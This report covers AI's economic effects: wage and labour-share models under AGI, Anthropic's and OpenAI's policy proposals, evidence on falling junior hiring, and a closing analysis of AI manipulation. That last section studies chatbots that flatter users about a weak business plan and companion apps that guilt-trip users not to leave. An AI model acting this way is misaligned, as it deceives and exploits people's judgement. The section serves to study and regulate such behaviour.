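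The law also affects whether he loses pay or loses his job. With no minimum wage, he has a job that pays $2 an hour, but if the minimum is $10, nobody can legally hire him at what his work is worth, and he becomes unemployed. If he then stops looking for work, he is no longer counted in the unemployment rate.

Computing power may stay expensive, though, because people keep finding new uses for it and chips need energy and factories. Two dollars would also buy more than it does today if AI had made most goods cheaper.

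### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes high wages as a product of the industrial age. Before it, land was scarce, and populations grew until most people earned just enough to survive. Industrialisation made workers the scarce input, and output in the advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since, with wages rising alongside. For a world with AGI and capable robots, he writes output as

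*Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *A* is know-how, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* is human labour and *M* is the machines that can replace it. The plus sign means that another machine worker adds to the labour supply exactly as another person would. Companies can build as many machine workers as they find profitable, so human labour is no longer scarce.

Korinek and Suh examine how wages change during the transition to AGI. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each one requires, starting with the least. Wages can collapse before machines can do every task.

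In a simple model, an economy needs equal amounts of every task and has 100 workers, plus machines that can do the work of another 300. If machines can do 70% of the tasks, the other 30% would ideally employ 120 people. There are only 100, so workers are scarce and well paid. If machines can do 80%, the remaining tasks need only 80 people. The other 20 have to compete with machines for work, and because workers are interchangeable, everyone's pay falls to what a machine costs. But if companies then build enough machines to do the work of 500 people, the remaining tasks need 120 people again and wages recover. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation.

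The table shows Korinek and Suh's four scenarios and the long-run result of a later paper by Restrepo. Korinek and Suh focus on wages, so the labour shares in their rows are what their model implies.

| Scenario | Tasks automated | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh: business as usual | A steady fraction each year, never all | Keep rising, about as fast as in the past century | Roughly stable |
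| Korinek and Suh: baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches | Heads towards zero |
| Korinek and Suh: aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse sooner | Heads towards zero |
| Korinek and Suh: burst, then long tail | Many soon, the hardest much later | Collapse, then recover and grow with output | Falls, then stabilises |
| Restrepo: AGI with abundant computing | All work essential to growth | Higher on average than without computers, but capped | Heads towards zero |

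The scenario that applies depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can get. The brain is finite, which suggests there is a limit, and in that case machines eventually reach it. If people can always move to harder work, and there is enough of it, wages can rise forever.

Scarce minerals or land would make things worse for workers, because machines would need them too. Automating research would help, because new know-how makes people more productive as well. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output. If some workers are harder for machines to replace than others, a shrinking group of the hardest to replace may earn more and more while the majority loses.

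### Restrepo: "We Won't Be Missed"

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) revisits the economic model from his earlier work with Acemoglu, this time assuming that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as energy, food and logistics, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature and crafts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He concludes that machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Those remaining jobs aren't a safe source of rising pay, because somebody would automate any job whose wage exceeded the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

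The labour share then can't exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *H* is the computing power needed to do everything people do and *Q* is all the computing power in machines. Since *Q* keeps growing and *H* hardly does, the share falls towards zero. How soon is very uncertain. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶, then replacing 8 billion people takes about 80,000 times what we have, and computing power would have to double 16 times before the limit fell to one half. If it takes only 10¹⁵, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, about 13 doublings would be enough.

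Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group gain. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they could earn at least what they earned before, so in an efficient economy their combined wages outside the zone can't be lower than that. The argument applies only to total wages, and individuals can still lose badly.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that even the total is safe. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing, but today's workers already benefit from computers, so the result doesn't show that AGI would leave them better off than they are now. The people in the zone would also need land and materials, which the AGI economy might buy up. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when resources are scarce, but expects AGI to make many of them more plentiful.

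This is also why the two papers seem to disagree about wages. Korinek and Suh compare wages under AGI with those just before it, when workers are still scarce and employers pay extra for them. Restrepo compares them with wages in a world without computers. He also expects the extra pay to disappear once machines can do every task in a person's occupation.

The transition matters as much as the outcome. If computing power limits automation, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise as they do. If methods are the limit and spare computing power is available, an occupation can lose its value almost as soon as a method for automating it works. Restrepo expects the second transition to be uneven and risky, with windfalls for people whose work machines can't do yet.

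### Hard cases

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Nobody would fill a stadium to watch a machine run 100 metres in four seconds, and more computing power wouldn't change that. The same may be true of priests. Restrepo doubts that this applies to therapy or medicine, where a patient might prefer a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best specialists. Amodei agrees and says his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy.

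Still, this case is a problem for the prediction that the labour share goes to zero. Computing caps wages only if it can replace the worker at some price. If people always spent a fifth of their income on things they wanted from another human being, the labour share could never fall below a fifth, however many machines there were. Demand does shift towards services such as entertainment and education as people get richer. But live sport and music pay a few performers very well and most others badly, and Amodei rightly notes that we would have to find work for nearly everyone.

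Licences also protect jobs. According to Anthropic's framework, about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and the law often requires a licensed person for tasks such as prescribing drugs or signing plans. Korinek and Suh use the word "nostalgic" for jobs that society keeps for people, such as that of a judge. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

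However, a rule that requires a doctor's signature doesn't set a minimum number of doctors. If AI prepares the diagnoses, one doctor might approve 200 a day. Licences also keep displaced workers out of the protected occupations, so Anthropic wants states to make those occupations easier to enter. That would help newcomers and lower prices, but it would probably also lower the pay of people already working in them.

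Physical work will probably take longer to automate. Korinek expects robots that can do any human task to be more than five years away, although he thinks AGI would design them if people hadn't already. Thompson and colleagues point out that automation can stay too expensive long after it becomes possible. They cite a study of computer vision in which people remained cheaper for some tasks for decades, even when the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite the best AI's score of only 16% on an ARC-AGI puzzle test in 2025, but Astra's results on a later version weaken that evidence.

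AI could hurt plumbers even though a robot can't fix a sink. If millions of office workers lost their jobs, some would retrain as plumbers, and plumbers' pay would fall. Amodei also argues that losing only the cognitive jobs would still be a larger and faster disruption than any before it.

The theory gives good reasons to expect that most people will earn very little from work if AGI becomes both complete and cheap. The prediction that labour's share of income will fall is firmer than that of mass unemployment, because unemployment depends on minimum wages, benefits and people's willingness to accept bad jobs.

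### What the companies propose

Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would expand the government's new investment accounts for newborns and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer tax credits to employers who move staff into new roles, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that slow displacement. The rules would have to cover every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

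The last tier begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. In the United States, that means above 25%, the rate Gizmodo gives for 1933. For this tier, Anthropic lists basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes as possibilities but says it isn't ready to recommend any of them.

Anthropic is fairly candid about the weaknesses. Wage insurance did well in an American study and less well in Canada and Germany. Tax credits can keep unproductive companies alive. The investment accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to only about $3,400 after 18 years. Using unemployment as the trigger is also a weakness, because wages could halve while unemployment stayed at 5%. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share as well.

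OpenAI's paper of April 2026 has a different emphasis. According to The Decoder, it proposes a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that expand automatically. The shorter week seems a poor defence against unemployment caused by AGI, because paying five days' wages for four days' work makes each hour of human labour 25% more expensive just as the machines get cheaper.

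OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Fortune (2026) reports that many readers questioned the company's motives. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* at least commits some money, with $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for early-career fellowships. That could pay for some good trials, but it is tiny compared with what the programmes themselves would cost.

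### Basic income, wealth funds, taxes and computing power

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. It is simple and reaches people the unemployment rate doesn't count. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. If AGI doubled output, the same payments would cost a twentieth of GDP. Basic income would be hardest to afford if AI displaced many workers without raising output much.

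Altman helped to fund a trial that paid 1,000 Americans that amount for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group. This suggests that the payments don't make people lazy, but it is little evidence of what life would be like in a country where most people can't find decent work.

A fall in labour's share of national income could also reduce tax revenue, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits. If the rates were 30% on wages and 15% on profits, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 30% would cut revenue from 24% of national income to 19.5%, just as more people needed support. That is why both companies discuss higher taxes on capital. Amodei suggests paying for basic income by raising the capital gains tax or by taxing "relevant companies", which would presumably include Anthropic.

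Anthropic also mentions taxes on AI use, based on computing power, revenue or tokens, which are the small pieces of text that models process. A tax per token would be easy to explain, but it would tax a nurse's question to an AI at the same rate as AI work that replaces an employee, and companies could run their models abroad to avoid the tax. A tax on replacing workers with AI would be better targeted, but officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused.

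A public wealth fund would own shares and pay citizens from the returns. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical blog post, cites a Financial Times report that Altman suggested giving 5% of OpenAI to such a fund and wanted other AI companies to do the same. If a company is worth $1 trillion, 5% would come to a one-time payment of about $150 per American, or $1,500 from ten such companies. The Fulcrum makes a similar complaint and prefers a permanent fund that the government builds up with borrowed money.

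A larger fund would have other problems. Futurism objects that it would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, though buying shares in every industry would reduce this risk. The government would also partly own companies it regulates. Americans worried about this in the 1930s, when Social Security was about to accumulate large reserves. According to the Hoover Institution, Congress restricted those reserves to government securities, partly to keep politicians from gaining influence over private business.

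Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Everyone might receive the rent on an equal share of the country's data centres. In his model this is the most logical remedy, because nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, and each person's payment would grow with the economy. Unlike land, however, chips have to be built and become obsolete within years. If the state took the returns, it would have to pay for new chips or leave investors enough profit to do so.

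All of these schemes are easier for countries that have AI companies to tax. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to a model whose profits go to California. Anthropic's framework notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, but its detailed proposals are for the United States. Even there, people would have to trust future governments to keep paying them. A later section considers whether citizens would have the power to insist on those payments if nobody needed their work.

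### Losing a purpose

Even if the payments arrive and are generous, Amodei thinks that finding meaning and purpose is "ultimately more important" than the money. Anthropic's framework says that financial support is necessary but not sufficient.

Restrepo's title refers to this problem. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, so people have reason to feel that their effort matters. In his AGI economy, hardly anyone would notice if half of us stopped. This may exaggerate how needed people feel now, since plenty of workers suspect their employer could replace them within a month. People would also still be missed as parents and friends. But many people get much of their standing and daily routine from a job, and a cheque wouldn't provide either.

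In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The residents had plenty of free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs. They were also very poor, which makes it hard to separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. A German study by Clemens Hetschko and colleagues, which comes closer to separating them, found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although they had no more work than before and their incomes hardly changed. Being out of work seems to have hurt them because others expected them to have a job.

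If so, the harm may be worst during the transition, when some people have lost their jobs but their neighbours haven't. Amodei is optimistic that people can find purpose even when AI is better than them at everything, and retirement is some evidence for this. But most retirees can look back on decades of work, unlike a 20-year-old who never gets a first job. Anthropic suggests spending part of the gains from AI on paid work in care and education, which would at least give that 20-year-old a job where people need her, since both fields are already short of staff.

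## Mass unemployment: what the labour market shows so far

The United States does not have mass unemployment at the end of 2026. In November, 4.0% of the labour force was out of work, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from narrower data, mostly on hiring of people in their early twenties, and economists disagree about how much of the pattern in these data AI explains.

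### The national figures

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years. The biggest cuts came in hotels, restaurants, transport, warehousing and government, most of which are not where one would first expect chatbots to affect jobs. Employers have added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from under 10,000 in 2025 but far below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. The country also needs fewer new jobs than before, because baby boomers are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving.

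First estimates of job growth are unreliable. October's gain was first reported as 165,000 jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) and was revised to 144,000 a month later.

Unemployment can also look low because people have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the year. Counting all of those people as unemployed would raise the rate to 4.6%, about the same as in November 2025. That assumption is pessimistic, since many of them probably retired. The number of people outside the labour force who say they want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million.

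The national figures rule out mass job losses, but they could easily miss smaller ones. If 200,000 programmers and call-centre workers lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. To find effects of that size, researchers compare occupations that AI could affect with those it couldn't.

### How researchers measure exposure

This comparison requires an exposure score for each occupation. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, whose ratings were also an input to Acemoglu's growth estimate. They took a government database of the tasks in each occupation and had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. In the usual version, a task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, one half if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.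 The occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks, and four score 1, four score one half and two score 0, bookkeeping gets 0.6.

This score measures where AI could save time, but not whether employers would respond by cutting staff or taking on more work. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to showing that by tracking which tasks people use Claude for and whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model, but it misses use of other companies' models.

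Which workers appear most exposed to AI can depend on the measure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores occupations by how well reinforcement learning suits their tasks. Mid-level staff are the most exposed, at 42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level workers and 34.2 for executives. Most of the worrying evidence so far concerns beginners, but this measure suggests that AI would hit people in mid-career first.

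### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which its three Stanford economists updated in August. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in the sample each month. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and track employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

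Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

The 19% gap comes from companies hiring fewer beginners, not from young workers losing their jobs. These workers have become less likely to leave or lose a job since 2022. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%. The decline in exposed jobs reduced total employment among 22–25-year-olds by about 6%. They make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the whole decline, it has removed less than 0.6% of the jobs in the sample.

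The best reason to suspect that AI is a cause is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where people mostly work with the model, employment is flat or rising. The declines are also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. Five other exposure measures give similar results, with employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth down by 10–13%.

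However, the ADP sample leans towards large firms and differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it was only 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services, so the effect may be real but limited to office work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

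### Rival explanations

Exposed occupations differ from the rest in many ways unrelated to AI. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are otherwise alike.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
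| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation, and the Stanford economists credit them with suggesting interest rates as an alternative. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies tend to hire less when borrowing costs more. But the table gives this explanation little support, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates affected software companies.

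The pandemic matters more. Payroll data partly support the main claim of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed in early 2020, then fell by about 30 points. The end of a temporary boom could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17 or so.

Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Jobs that AI can help with are often jobs people can do from home, and it's harder to train a beginner over video. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of hires going to junior staff has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level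 in all four countries. Once Lambert and Schindler account for remote work, the link with AI becomes much weaker. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline began in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The estimate is rough, and the rise was small, from 3.1% to about 3.7%. The paper also examines a large company that hired fewer beginners while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, the company went back to hiring them, except on teams spread over several locations. One company can't prove the general case, but this example shows how remote work could keep young people out of jobs.

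The Stanford economists reply that the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

Remote work probably explains much of the early fall in junior hiring. It is a less convincing explanation for why the gap widened between 2025 and 2026, long after the big shift to working from home had ended. The effects of remote work and AI may also combine, because companies that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI.

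Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, which might mean something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

### Studies that find little or no effect

If companies are hiring fewer graduates for office jobs, graduate unemployment should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for this using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers, because new graduates' unemployment is always higher in those months. The new graduates' rate did not spike or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates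 and young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the conclusion.

The survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate increase in their unemployment. It also counts a graduate who takes a job in a café as employed. That may explain why this result is consistent with the payroll data, where young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations.

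The job market has worsened for recent graduates relative to workers overall, whatever the cause. Zahn (2026), in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, cites an unemployment rate of 5.6% for recent graduates in the spring, compared with 4.2% for all workers. Four years earlier the two rates were almost equal. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause.

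The most precise null result comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) for 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after. A later version of the paper rules out changes in earnings or hours of more than 2% after two years, even in early-career jobs. Their March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again finds no effect, although most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots by then.

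This is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about agents. The method can also miss harm that falls on everyone in an occupation. If cheap machine translation lowers all translators' rates equally, comparing those who use it with those who don't will not reveal the drop.

Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a study in March 2026. They measured exposure by combining ratings of which tasks language models could do and data on what people use Claude for at work, giving more weight to tasks that people automate completely. Programmers were the most exposed. Unemployment among the most exposed workers had not risen systematically since late 2022. There were tentative signs that 22–25-year-olds were starting fewer jobs in exposed occupations, with a drop of about 14% that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic's chief executive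 warns of heavy job losses, but the company's economists found little evidence of them, and their one worrying result is consistent with Stanford's.

### Whether AI can do paid work

The effects might be small partly because AI still can't do most jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, described earlier, the best published score is only 15.8%. Scores are higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In 2025, the best models matched or beat the expert almost half the time, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

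Tasks in the GDPval test take a person about seven hours on average and come with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects in another test, the Remote Labor Index, take more than 25 hours on average.

Even the higher score wouldn't mean that 83% of the work disappears. Suppose an analyst takes four hours to write a report, and an AI writes reports that are good enough 83% of the time. If the analyst has to spend an hour checking each report and four hours rewriting each bad one, ten reports take about 17 hours instead of 40. If clients want the same number of reports, the firm can cut more than half its analysts. If reports get cheaper and clients order 2.4 times as many, the firm still needs all of them.

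Most jobs also include tasks that nobody can hand over in a written brief. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at their work within five years. AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals still struggle to find enough radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

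Many employers haven't tried to replace anyone yet. In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, about one American firm in five says it uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of workers say they do. Both figures can be right, because the Census survey counts a two-person hairdresser's the same as a bank, and some employees use AI without telling anyone. In all these surveys, "using AI" may mean only drafting an occasional email.

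### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, attributed about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in the United States in 2025 to AI, or less than 5%. The firm relies on the reasons companies give for their cuts.

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate AI's effect on jobs, because investors would rather hear that AI has made staff unnecessary than that sales are weak or managers hired too many people. When Block, a payments company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 staff because of AI, its share price jumped by around 20%. Block had more than doubled its workforce since 2019, so it might have made cuts anyway. Klarna, a Swedish lender, said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, then started hiring people again because quality had suffered.

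The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it couldn't do any of the jobs companies were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but layoff filings in New York State offer some support for his view. Since March 2025 the state has asked employers who file legal notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason, and almost a year later reportedly none had said yes. Some of them may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, so this doesn't show that AI played no part.

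Unemployment benefit claims are probably more trustworthy than either kind of announcement, because they don't depend on what employers want people to believe. A 2026 study of Californian claims, which the Stanford economists cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. The payroll data show nothing similar among young workers. If the same pattern appeared in other states' claims, it would be more worrying than company press releases.

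### Forecasts that have come due

The first year of Amodei's one-to-five-year forecast ended in May 2026 with unemployment far below the 10–20% he had warned of. For the rate to reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about 10 million, or roughly 240,000 a month from now. Unemployment rose faster than that in the 2008–09 recession, so the forecast could still come true, but the increase would have to last about twice as long as it did then.

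Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. The summer figures don't support this. Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. Mustafa Suleyman predicted in February 2026 that AI would be able to do most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

The people who dismissed the fear of mass unemployment haven't been proved right either. Junior hiring has fallen most in the occupations where people hand their tasks to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Jensen Huang of Nvidia that talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense".

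### What the start of mass displacement would look like

Freelancers would probably lose work to AI first, because a client can drop them without laying anyone off. There is already some evidence of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. But demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24% over a similar period.

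Companies would then stop replacing people who leave. This hurts beginners most, which roughly matches the Stanford data. In mass displacement, layoffs would also rise in exposed occupations, experienced staff would lose jobs as well as beginners, and the people laid off would take longer to find new work. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that their method would clearly detect a doubling of unemployment, from 3% to 6%, among the most exposed quarter of workers.

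A recession could produce many of the same signs, so researchers would also need to look at output. In an ordinary recession, companies lay people off because they are selling less. If AI were replacing workers, the companies that used it most would cut staff while their sales held up or grew. Later, pay would probably also fall in jobs less exposed to AI.

The Stanford economists now update their public indicators monthly, so a wave of layoffs among experienced programmers or accountants should become visible fairly quickly. But the most detailed data in their August paper end in June 2026, and companies have had only a few months to reorganise around the agents released since then.

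## Manipulation

In written conversations, AI systems now do some selling, canvassing and fundraising work better than professionals. Few people mind when a charity asks openly for a donation. The fear is that AI systems, which can hold millions of conversations at once, will influence people in ways they would resent if they understood how it worked. Researchers have good evidence that AI can change people's minds, but weaker evidence that manipulative tactics are the reason or that the changes last.

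### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits the person's judgement.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation more narrowly as hidden influence. They say a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Rational persuasion offers reasons the person can weigh, and coercion leaves only one sensible option. Both are normally visible to the person being influenced. The victim of a mugging, for example, knows what is happening. Someone who has been manipulated finds out later, if at all, and feels played.

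On this account, deception is one kind of manipulation, as when a man gets his partner to clean the house by lying about a visit from her mother. But a manipulator can also use guilt, temptation or people's tendency to follow the crowd, without saying anything false. Some nudges are also manipulative. A nutrition label helps shoppers think, whereas putting salad at eye level works best on people who don't notice the placement. Susser and his co-authors call the salad placement plausibly manipulative but allow that it may be justified.

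They think manipulation's deepest harm is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This seems right for small cases, such as a shopper who falls for a fake countdown timer but still runs her own life.

The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to AI, because a system may manipulate people even if its designers never wanted it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines four aspects of manipulation and explains why each is hard to measure.

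| Aspect | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people raise the system's reward in training? | A system may never act on an incentive, or may copy manipulation from its training text without having one |
| Intent | Does the system choose its behaviour for the effect on the person? | Researchers can't easily read a language model's plans |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Asking people about this can prompt them to say yes |
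| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened |

"Intent" here distinguishes a system that pressures someone by accident from one that does so systematically because pressure works, and implies nothing about consciousness.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The test in Article 5(1)(a), which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, breaks into its elements, has roughly five conditions:

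1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

A related rule bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this rule has the same condition about significant harm.

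Susser and his co-authors require intent but not harm, while the EU AI Act does nearly the reverse. Because the Act requires only an "effect", the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. This makes the ban easier to apply to AI, where intent is hard to prove.

The harm condition is more of a problem. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning, even when it fails or does no further damage. They add that small harms to individuals can amount to a large harm to society. It is not obvious how a court would treat a chatbot that tricked a million people out of two euros each.

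### Three hard cases

In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. This was persuasion, because the chatbot changed beliefs people cared about by giving them evidence they could check. It would have been closer to manipulation if the chatbot had posed as a fellow believer. Costello's group reported in 2026 that language models are also good at talking people *into* conspiracy theories.

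Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her mediocre business plan, and it tells her the plan is brilliant. Nobody at the company wants her to believe this, so on the hidden-influence account it is manipulation only if we attribute intentions to the model. But if users rate flattering replies higher, training gives the model an incentive to flatter, and she can't see that incentive. She asked for an assessment and could easily mistake the praise for one, so it exploits her judgement whatever anyone intended. Under the Act, a court would also have to accept that praise is a manipulative or deceptive technique and that she suffered significant harm, which might include losing her savings.

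In the last case, a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, pleads with its user not to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested this on six platforms. A GPT model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each platform and identified six manipulative tactics. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

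The user can read the plea, so the tactic isn't hidden. Susser and his co-authors suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. That seems strained, since guilt can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. The pleading is manipulative because it replaces a reason to stay with a feeling of obligation to a piece of software. The Act's rule on vulnerability might cover an app that does this to children. Ten more minutes of chatting would hardly count as significant harm, though months of dependence could.

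### Three routes

People can use AI to manipulate other people. Scammers and government propaganda offices used to need staff to talk to their targets, but now an AI model can do it.

Companies can also make a product manipulative by accident, when they tune it to keep people engaged or win their approval. The remedy in that case is to change what training rewards, since malicious customers are not the cause and banning them would not help.

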